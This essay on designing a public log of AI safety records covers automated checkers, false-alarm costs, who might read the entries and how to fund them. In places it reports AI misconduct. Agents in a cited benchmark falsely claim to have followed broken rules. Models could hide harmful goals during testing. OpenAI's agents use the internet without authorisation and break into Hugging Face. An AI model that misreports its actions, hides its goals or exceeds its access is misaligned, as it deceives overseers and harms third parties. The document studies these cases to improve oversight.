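The longest experience with such software comes from certificates. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Kumar, Wang and colleagues introduced ZLint, a linter, which is a program that tests files against format rules. They went through the two main rulebooks by hand and turned the testable clauses into 220 short checks. One check reports an error if a certificate's version number isn't 3. Each check includes the date its rule took effect, so ZLint doesn't apply newer rules to older certificates.

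One processor core can check 327,000 certificates an hour. At that speed, two cores could keep up with the 15 million records a day that the logs were gaining in 2022. Kumar and colleagues ran ZLint on 240 million certificates that browsers trusted. The results for some of the years were:

| Year of issue | Certificates | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
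| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The rate fell partly because a few large, careful authorities came to issue most certificates. Let's Encrypt, for example, had made errors in only 13 of 37 million certificates. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, by 92%. Linters don't explain most of that drop, because it had largely happened by 2015, and certlint, the program that inspired ZLint, came out in 2016.

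Nearly half of the organisations that issued certificates made errors in at least a tenth of them, and most of these organisations were small. Kumar and colleagues reviewed 6,069 posts on Mozilla's mailing list and found that people discussed the large organisations' errors but rarely mentioned the small organisations. A free linter that detected such errors had been available for more than a year by then, but that had not been enough to draw attention to them.

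Among authorities that had issued more than 100,000 certificates, those with high error rates were more likely to have lost browsers' trust. The correlation was 0.71, or 0.58 after grouping the authorities by parent company. Browsers had not acted over format errors alone, which suggests these errors are a useful sign of wider carelessness. But the evidence is thin because the large authorities that lost trust belonged to only two companies.

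The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-75* (2024) later made linting compulsory under the industry's rules, with the support of all 25 authorities and all three browser makers that voted. According to Mozilla's *CA/Required or Recommended Practices*, authorities had until 15 March 2025 to start checking certificates before issuing them. This benefits authorities because an error they catch before signing does not count as misissuance.

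Linters can also be wrong. A correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* lists seven organisations whose error rates were inflated by two bugs in ZLint. Two of them, D-Trust and Microsec, had reported the problem. Any checker of AI entries would need a similar way for developers to challenge its results.

A linter finds only the faults that somebody has written a rule for. In *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract from the technical standards 95 rules about international text, such as domain names in Chinese characters. They reviewed the rules by hand and found 50 that earlier studies had not covered. Their linter found faults in 0.72% of 34.8 million certificates containing such text. The same method would suit an AI log, since people would have to check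 the rules only once and an ordinary program could then apply them to every entry.

### Whether an entry is complete

AI developers don't share a format for their safety documents, so even missing information is hard to detect. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards, the descriptions developers publish alongside models. They counted 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

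The paper's software searches the web for documents on 23 topics, such as tests for deception. Three language models then label the coverage of each topic as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The paper reports no comparison with human scorers, so it does not show that the scoring is accurate.

A high score for completeness is also weak evidence of safety. xAI was among the companies that scored about 80%, but seven months later it failed the Future of Life Institute's index, in which reviewers judged companies' practices.

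*ES-Trace* (2026) compared a language model with people at judging what the makers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing. Two people scored 80 items without seeing the model's answers. They gave the same score 79% of the time, and the model matched them 69% of the time. On a measure that also gives credit for near misses, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Hiding the model's answers from human raters matters in these tests. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), three AI safety researchers scored how similar pairs of policy documents were, and their scores were close to one another. But the researchers could see the language model's summaries and comparisons, which may have made their scores more alike.

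A reporting standard makes the task easier by settling in advance what a document should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) does this for tests of chemical and biological dangers, with 28 criteria in six categories. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes with a three-page template for developers to fill in. The table applies one criterion from each category to the entry for Example-4:

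| Category | What a report should state | Does the entry state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would rule the danger in or out | Partly: it gives a 50% threshold |
| Construction and grading | Type of question and scoring method | No |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | Which safeguards were active during the test | No |
| Performance | Number of runs and margin of uncertainty | No |
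| Baseline | How human experts scored | No |
| Interpretation | What evidence would overturn the conclusion | No |

Software could fill in the last column for every entry in a log. A required field for the number of runs would also force a developer that ran the test ten times to admit it or lie.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving a sample question.

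Small details of a test can change what its score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had a single correct choice. The test's maker later recommended a harder version that requires the model to pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier test had hidden.

Reed and colleagues did this work by hand. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors met to settle disagreements, and the developers had a chance to object. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgment unavoidable. Software should be able to answer "How many questions were there?" fairly easily, but "Is the description detailed enough?" would be harder.

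### Whether an entry follows the developer's rules

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested whether language models can judge compliance with the EU's AI Act:

1. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The researchers steered two thirds of the extracts towards breaking the law.
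2. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).
3. Ten language models did the same, and the researchers compared their scores with the median human score.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within one point of the human median on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. OpenAI's small o3 mini was much too lenient, scoring above the human median 54.2% of the time and below it only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

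Newer models would probably do better, but the human experts agreed only moderately in their scores, which limits how precisely anyone could measure the improvement. One extract about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Marino and colleagues also note that courts have yet to interpret the Act, so even good lawyers have little to guide them.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work with the accounting firm PwC Germany, whose main concern was to avoid approving text that breaks the rules. The study also found that instructions that worked for one model did not necessarily work for another, so a reader of an AI log would have to retest a checker after changing its model.

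*ComplianceNLP* (2026) examines 100 errors made by its own software, which extracts obligations from financial regulations. In 34 the software misjudged where a long passage began or ended, in 28 it failed to follow a reference to another document, and in 19 hedged wording left it unclear whether something was obligatory.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers hedge important steps in their frameworks, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". People also struggle with such wording. When researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the ambiguous wording of the promises was one of the main reasons they initially disagreed.

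The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a passage of this kind. A checker that returned only "compliant" or "not compliant" would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading and the Midas Project's. Showing a human reader the three conflicting passages would have been more useful.

### What false alarms cost

Two thirds of the extracts in AIReg-Bench leaned towards violations, which would probably be much rarer in a real log. Suppose that a log receives 10,000 entries a year and 20 of them are real violations. (Release approvals alone would not reach that number, but a log that recorded every evaluation and waiver might.) A checker catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other entries:

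- true alarms: 90% of 20 = 18
- false alarms: 2% of 9,980 ≈ 200
- human work, at three hours an alarm: 218 × 3 ≈ 650 hours

That is about four months' work for one person, who would find eleven false alarms for every real one and could easily develop alert fatigue. The workload depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of human work |
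|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 64% | 84 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 27% | 204 |
| 2% | 200 | 8% | 653 |
| 5% | 499 | 3% | 1,551 |
| 10% | 998 | 2% | 3,048 |

Spending three hours on every entry would take 30,000 hours, and even the worst of these checkers would cut that by about nine tenths. Catching 100% of violations instead of 90% would add only six hours.

The checker also changes who has a reason to read. In the inspection game, catching a violation was worth $100,000 to the reader. A randomly chosen entry has a 0.2% chance of hiding a violation, so reading it earns $200 on average, less than the $450 cost of three hours at $150 an hour. Reading an entry flagged by the checker with a 2% false-alarm rate earns about $8,300 on average. But if settling each alarm took the full $20,000 of expert time assumed earlier, reading flagged entries would be worth the cost only if the false-alarm rate were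 below about 0.7%.

One checker in another field has done better. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) describes a test on 10,841 sentences from patents, in which the software caught all 543 that broke the rules. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 8.83%, which fits its other figures only if it is the share of flags that were wrong. That means about 53 false alarms among 10,298 sound sentences, or 0.5%.

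The patent checker's task was easier because one sentence in twenty broke the rules. With the same accuracy on the 10,000 log entries, it would catch all 20 violations and raise 51 false alarms, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. Its mistakes came mostly from unusual phrasing, complicated conditional sentences and specialist terms, all of which an AI safety entry could easily contain.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more violations. At one setting, *ComplianceNLP*'s software missed about 2.1 obligations in a 100-page document and raised 1.3 false alerts a day. At the setting its creators chose for real use, it missed 0.7 obligations and raised 3.7 false alerts. At three hours each, those alerts would take about 11 hours a day, which is too much for one person.

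Falling model prices won't reduce this bill much, because most of it is for human work. At the six cents per model that Mamirov and colleagues paid, checking 10,000 entries would cost $600, while 650 hours of human work at $150 an hour would cost almost $98,000. Cheaper models would help more if readers had several different models examine each flagged entry before a person did, provided the models didn't all make the same mistakes.

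### Whether an entry is true

Software can catch some false entries by comparing them with others. Two entries might give different scores for the same test run, or an approval might be dated before the test it relies on. Such comparisons would catch careless developers more often than careful ones.

An entry could also be false without any person having lied. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the reports that AI agents wrote after breaking a rule during realistic work tasks. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have followed the rule in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. A developer that let an agent run its evaluations and write the log entries might therefore publish false statements without knowing it.

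Even an honestly reported result may not support the developer's conclusion. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions behind the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The testers must have thought of all the relevant threats, failure on the test must imply failure at the real task, and the testers must have gotten the model to perform at its best. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions. A program could easily check that an entry states them, but experts would have to decide whether they hold, and the paper argues that many can't yet be well justified.

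Some safety claims can't be verified by any reader who has only test results. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a harmful goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They want evaluators to look inside the model as well. In research they cite, simple programs that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. A public log wouldn't give those programs the access they need.

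### Checkers that developers run themselves

A developer could check its own entries before logging them, as certificate authorities do. This would remove many honest mistakes, but outsiders would need to know that the checker worked. D-Trust, the German authority that had reported a bug in ZLint, later overestimated its own software. *D-Trust* (Entschew, 2026) gives the company's account.

When linting became compulsory, D-Trust decided that its existing checks were good enough. On 15 March 2026, those checks failed to stop 19 precertificates valid for 203 days, over the 200-day limit. A separate linter, which D-Trust ran only after signing, caught them. The company reported the error on Mozilla's public tracker, where people asked how it checked certificates before signing.

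D-Trust reviewed its checks again and still thought they complied. After another question on 29 March it brought in an outside expert, and four days later it stopped issuing certificates from the affected systems. It concluded that it had issued 57,565 certificates over more than a year without the required linting. It installed ZLint and another widely used linter the same day, and by 7 April it had revoked all the affected certificates that were still valid. Software had caught the 19 faulty files, but D-Trust recognized that the required linting was missing only after people questioned its checks.

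A developer that can run the public's checker in advance can reword an entry until it passes. Kumar and colleagues saw only a slight risk that authorities would learn to satisfy linters while neglecting larger problems, partly because the rules keep changing. The risk is probably greater when the checker is a language model, which responds to tone and phrasing. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documents to get a favourable assessment. Mamirov and colleagues propose a live dashboard that would show developers their scores and gaps. This would help honest developers improve, but others could use it to find the wording that scores best.

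In the example of 10,000 entries, the checker caught 18 of 20 violations. If half of the violations were deliberate, and the developers responsible had reworded those entries until they passed, the checker would catch only 9, all of them accidental. The public would miss the deliberate violations, which matter most.

Keeping the checker secret would make it harder for developers to rehearse against it, but would stop anyone else from testing it. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that people who use language models as judges publish the model's name and version, the date they used it, and their exact instructions. A watchdog could publish its criteria beforehand, and the model and instructions only after each round of checks. Developers would then know what to disclose but couldn't rehearse against the same checker, at least until the next round.

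The watchdog would also need to know how many violations its checker missed. Reading a random sample of the entries that passed would reveal little, because only two of the roughly 9,800 would be violations, and a sample of 100 would have about a 2% chance of including one. A better test would be to add false entries to a private copy of the log and count how many the checker caught. People who know how developers disguise bad results would have to write those entries and keep inventing new ones as developers adapted.

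## Proposals for giving readers a stake and paying them

A checker can flag a suspicious entry, but a person has to pursue it. Domain owners can pursue a bad certificate because they have a stake in the outcome, private knowledge, a narrow search and standing to object. Nobody outside an AI developer has all four advantages for a safety approval. Some people have two or three, and a log's designers could supply some of what they lack.

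### Who could be an interested party

The table tests five candidates against those four advantages, assuming that an entry names the people and organisations involved in the test.

| Candidate | Stake | Private knowledge | Narrow search | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Its reputation | Its own results | Its own name | Whatever its contract allows |
| Employee who ran or approved the test | Career and conscience, which may conflict | Often the full story | Their own name | Legal protection, but no right to an answer |
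| Business customer | Its products | How the model behaves in use | Models it buys | Its contract; complaints to the EU's AI Office |
| Insurer | Claims it may have to pay | Answers it demanded before selling the policy | Its policyholders | Can refuse cover |
| Organisation harmed by a model | The damage | Evidence from its own systems | None until it knows whose model it was | Can sue |

The outside evaluator is the closest equivalent to a domain owner. If it measured 52% for Example-4 and the developer logged 38%, the evaluator would notice the difference on comparing the two. The log's operator could also refuse any entry that quotes an evaluator but lacks that evaluator's digital signature.

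A developer could get around that rule by leaving the evaluator out. To prevent this, the developer would have to name the evaluator when it logged its plan for the test, so that the evaluator could object if no result appeared. The evaluator's contract would have to allow the objection, and some contracts wouldn't. Transluce, for example, can't publish results about OpenAI's internal models.

Employees know more, but the person who approved an entry is a poor choice to check it, because they may be responsible for any falsehood in it. The person who ran the test is a better candidate but may come under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in September that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters about an incident in which the company's agents targeted a wiki. The employees had known about it for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after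 Reuters reported it, and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

A business customer could notice that a model behaves differently from the one described in the log entry, especially if hardware-signed results let the customer confirm which version it was using. But a bank that uses Example-4 to answer customers' questions has little reason to study a biology test.

An insurer has a broader interest because it may have to pay for harm to strangers. But if a developer has $100 million of cover and its model does $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss, just as the research group in the earlier free-riding example received only 1% of the benefit. Insurers can also avoid the risk by excluding AI from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require developers that sell to the state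 to have explicit cover for AI risks. Explicit cover would give insurers a reason to read a log, at least for losses up to each policy's limit.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew

Hugging Face was in the last candidate's position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It had a large stake and much private knowledge. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, knew which kinds of data the intruder had reached, and had told law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that it had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

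OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating unexpectedly and using the internet when they shouldn't |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cybersecurity evaluation; the on-call team advises that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find a serious compromise of an internal system and take it offline |
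| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert but sees no connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

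The companies made the connection when OpenAI found login credentials among its agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Ayer and ICANN had solved the example.com case in a similar way.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It reports that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communications, although another team had seen some of them in May. So even inside the company, nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put the available records together. Delangue thought developers should routinely analyse their agents' records, and told Fortune (2026) that this "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

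A log of release approvals would not have included the research prototype that did most of the damage, but a log of dangerous evaluations might have helped. If every developer had recorded when it was testing hacking skills with safeguards off, Hugging Face would have had a short list of companies to call. This might have saved several days, though it wouldn't have prevented the intrusion. Developers would probably resist publishing their test schedules.

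### Who acted afterwards

Hugging Face had the clearest right to sue OpenAI but hadn't done so by the end of September. Delangue instead asked for the agents' full records and $100 million of computing power to build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI committed to neither and had no obligation to.

OpenAI later shared some of the records, about 1,300 agent transcripts, with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which published a 91-page analysis. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the missed signals in May and June.

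State officials acted faster than the courts. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts told OpenAI in a letter to preserve its records, stop this kind of hacking evaluation and protect whistleblowers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* reports that Alabama's attorney general, one of the fifteen, opened an investigation and issued a subpoena.

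The first lawsuit came from a group that the agents hadn't attacked. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and isn't seeking damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", wasn't acting.

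To have standing, LASST had to show that it had itself been injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. If courts accepted this, almost any watchdog could gain standing through its ordinary work. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In September 2025, a federal court in Hawaii found that an AI safety advocate with a weaker connection lacked standing to challenge OpenAI's products. According to Midpage (2025), the court let him amend most of his claims.

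Whitmer said there were structural reasons for Hugging Face's inaction but did not explain them in his published remarks. One may be that OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer. Delangue had also said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An injured party may decide that a dispute isn't worth pursuing, so a log that relied on victims to complain would also need someone else with standing to do so.

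### How other logs find an owner for each entry

Some logs avoid the problem by making sure that each entry has an owner whose device or company can recognise a false one. Encrypted messaging apps have to know which cryptographic key belongs to each user. If the company running the app gave out a false key for Alice, it could read messages meant for her. Hicks describes CONIKS, a design in which the company keeps a tamper-evident directory of names and keys. The check works like this:

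1. Alice's phone creates her key and registers it in the directory.
2. The app regularly looks up Alice's entry.
3. It compares the listed key with the one on her phone.
4. If they differ, the app warns her.

Alice doesn't need to understand the directory or remember to read it. Apple introduced a similar check for iMessage in 2023, so the idea is already in use outside research.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, works more like Certificate Transparency. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains that a publisher logs in with an account such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log. If a thief signs a program with the publisher's account, the publisher can find an entry in the log that it didn't create. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) suggests that organisations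 run their own monitor or hire one, then compare its alerts with internal records to see who authorised each signing.

Many software publishers are volunteers who won't monitor a log themselves. *Speranza* (2023), which proposes a signing system, observes that package maintainers usually visit the repository only to publish a release, so it has general monitors check every change of ownership, about 12 an hour. Software run by a stranger can do these checks because the repository also records who may change each package, and the monitor only has to confirm that each change followed that rule.

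That isn't possible with messaging keys. A general monitor can confirm that everyone sees the same directory, but only a key's owner knows whether it changed because she bought a new phone.

An AI log could use both methods. A developer could publish a list of the people allowed to approve a release, and anyone's software could confirm that one of them had signed. The outside evaluator's computer could compare the logged test result with its own files, as Alice's phone does, and raise an alarm if they differed. Neither check would catch an inadequate test that the developer and the evaluator had described accurately, so the log would still need paid readers.

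### What ten readers would cost

Suppose that ten expert readers cost $250,000 each a year, including overheads, or $2.5 million in total. This illustrative sum is small compared with the revenue of the industry whose records they would read. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. At that rate, OpenAI alone took in $2.5 million in a little over an hour, and its revenue has grown since.

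The sum is larger relative to the budgets of the government bodies that do this work now. It is a quarter of the $10 million that Congress allotted to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for 2026, and about 3% of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

At the earlier price of $20,000 per entry, ten readers could study 125 entries a year. If reading a random 11% of entries is enough to deter violations, as in the earlier inspection game, ten readers could monitor a log that receives roughly 1,100 entries a year. The same money would pay for only about 18 reviews as thorough as METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

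### Six ways to pay them

The money could come from several places, and each would favour a different kind of reading:

| Source | Who chooses the reader | What earns the money | In quiet years | Likely route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | A public board | Reading an agreed number of entries | Pay continues | Lobbying over the board's members and budget |
| Public grants | Government or a research council | Staff time or a good proposal | Ministers may cut the budget | A government courting AI investment |
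| Philanthropy | The donor | Work the donor values | The donor may move on | The donor's opinions and investments |
| Subscriptions | Customers | Alerts that customers find useful | Customers may cancel | Dependence on large subscribers, including developers |
| Bounties | Readers choose themselves | Violations caught | Income stops | A developer paying more for silence |
| Legal costs | Readers choose themselves | Cases won or settled | Income stops | Settlements that pay the plaintiff but change little |

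#### Levies and public grants

A levy suits routine reading best because developers pay it whether or not anyone finds a violation. A similar fee on listed companies provides most of the funding for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect those companies' auditors. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, even if the previous inspection went well.

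*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposed body would mainly check evaluators, so a board that also read developers' entries would need wider powers.

A levy-funded board like the PCAOB is vulnerable to leaks and to politicians. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. A board that read 11% of a log would have to keep its selection secret, because a developer that knew which entries the board would read could lie in the others. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, though the provision didn't survive in the Senate.

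The European Union charges very large online platforms an annual fee for supervising them, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Under that formula, an AI developer that loses money would pay nothing. A levy on revenue would avoid this, and a levy of 0.0125% on $20 billion of revenue would be enough to pay the ten readers.

Public grants already support safety institutes, but those institutes mainly test models. A research council would be even less likely to pay for routine reading because it looks for new ideas. A government could instead hire permanent readers, provided it didn't treat publication as a substitute for them. In England, the government replaced formal audits of local authorities with a duty to publish data. Ferry and Eckersley, cited by Hicks, found that this weakened accountability, partly because the data came with so little explanation.

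#### Philanthropy and subscriptions

Charitable money can start a project quickly. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support large projects. That would pay ten readers for almost seven years. Donors can also support dull work that nobody else will pay for, as the Arnold Foundation did with the TrialsTracker.

The drawback is that a few donors dominate AI safety funding, and some have ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune backs Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. That needn't bias the people he funds, but a developer they criticised would cite it as evidence of bias. Several donors paying into one fund for a fixed term would reduce the risk.

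Subscriptions have worked for certificate monitoring. For AI, 100 businesses each paying $25,000 a year would pay for the ten readers. The businesses would mostly want to know about reliability and data leaks.

Subscribers can also share what they buy, which brings back free riding. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they switched to charging the companies whose debt they rated and so came to depend on those companies for income. One common explanation for the switch is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to read the ratings without paying.

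#### Bounties and legal costs

In computer security, companies commonly pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered similar rewards to people who can get around their models' safeguards. For a public log, a bounty would suit insiders better than people reading entries at random.

Each of the ten readers can study 12.5 entries a year. If 1% of entries contain a hidden violation and a reader never misses one, that reader would find one violation every eight years on average. A $100,000 bounty would therefore bring in an average of $12,500 a year, while a salaried reader costs $250,000. The bounty would have to be $2 million to match that amount.

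Recovering legal costs has the same weakness, and the reader must also win. But readers don't have to persuade a board or donor that a case is worth bringing. Environmental groups have relied on cost recovery for decades, and LASST is asking for its lawyers' fees in the OpenAI case. However, the court will decide whether LASST can sue before it considers who pays, and SB 53 gives private readers no right to sue. Unless legislators change that, cost recovery will support a few cases under other laws and very little routine reading.

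A levy that pays for a fixed number of readings therefore looks like the best source of funding for everyday work, and bounties should be reserved for insiders. Nobody has tried this combination for AI safety records. Philanthropy is a more realistic way to begin because it doesn't need a new law.

### Planted test entries

A different risk with salaried readers is that they stop reading carefully. People are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

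Airports deal with this by programming X-ray machines to insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Screeners learn right afterwards that the weapon was a test. The operator of an AI log could likewise plant entries with known faults.

Planting violations among the entries could, in principle, support readers who live on bounties. If 100 entries included one real violation and 19 planted ones, and each earned its finder $100,000, the rewards would total $2 million, the same as the cost of reading all 100 at $20,000 each. But $1.9 million of that would go to finding planted violations. The funder would save almost nothing compared with paying people to read, although it would know that they had read the entries.

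Planting a few entries among those assigned to salaried readers would be cheaper. If 10 of the 125 entries were plants, reading them would use $200,000 of staff time a year. If the readers caught 7 of the 10, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the board would need several years of results to measure it well.

The harder problem is hiding the plants. A private copy of the log can test software that has no access to the original, but a human reader could compare the copy with the public log and find every false entry in seconds. The plants would therefore have to go into the public log, which never deletes anything. One way to do this would be:

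1. The board and the developers agree on the planted entries.
2. The board publishes a hash of the list, combined with a random number so that nobody can work out the list by guessing.
3. The developers add the entries to the log.
4. After three months the board publishes the list and the random number, and anyone can confirm that they match the hash.
5. The developers add a correction for each planted entry.

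The hash would stop a developer caught in a real violation from claiming it was a test, but a developer could still privately warn a friendly reader about the planted tests.

Customers could also rely on a false record for three months. The planted records should therefore make a model look worse than it is, for example by leaving out a required test that the developer had run. This would be safer, but it would test whether readers notice gaps and contradictions, not whether they can detect a convincing lie. Lawmakers might also need to create an exception to SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework.

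Planted faults are routine at airports, and blockchain researchers have studied them in simulations, but they are only an idea for a log of AI approvals.

### A duty to answer complaints

A reader who finds a real violation needs somebody to respond. The one-day deadline for certificate authorities would be too short for a dispute about a biology test, but a developer could reasonably acknowledge a complaint within a few days and answer it with reasons within a month.

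The developer's answer should go into the log beside the disputed entry, so that other readers can judge it and need not ask the same question. If the answer depends on confidential evidence, the developer could show that evidence to an outside evaluator, who would state publicly whether it supports the answer.

Such a duty would attract poor complaints, as the SEC's rewards did. Requiring each complaint to identify a log entry and the rule or fact that the entry contradicts would remove many of them. A developer that still received 200 complaints a year and spent ten hours on each would need about one extra employee. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes legal protection for good-faith safety research. Extending this protection to complaints would help small groups that can't afford a legal fight.

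If developers only had a duty to reply, they could send a reply with no substance, so complainants would need a right to appeal to a regulator. The regulator would also need a deadline. As a precedent, European data protection law lets a person take an authority to court if it doesn't handle their complaint, or doesn't report on its progress within three months.

The Hugging Face case shows how long it can take without one. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, about three months after the intrusion. It can fine companies that don't answer such requests or that give misleading information. Both companies replied, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that a decision on formal investigations could slip to January.

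Under a duty to answer complaints, deadlines would be easy to enforce. If the log recorded the date of every complaint and reply, software could list overdue answers each morning, as the TrialsTracker does for overdue trial results. Regulators could then fine a developer for missing a deadline without first deciding who was right about the test.
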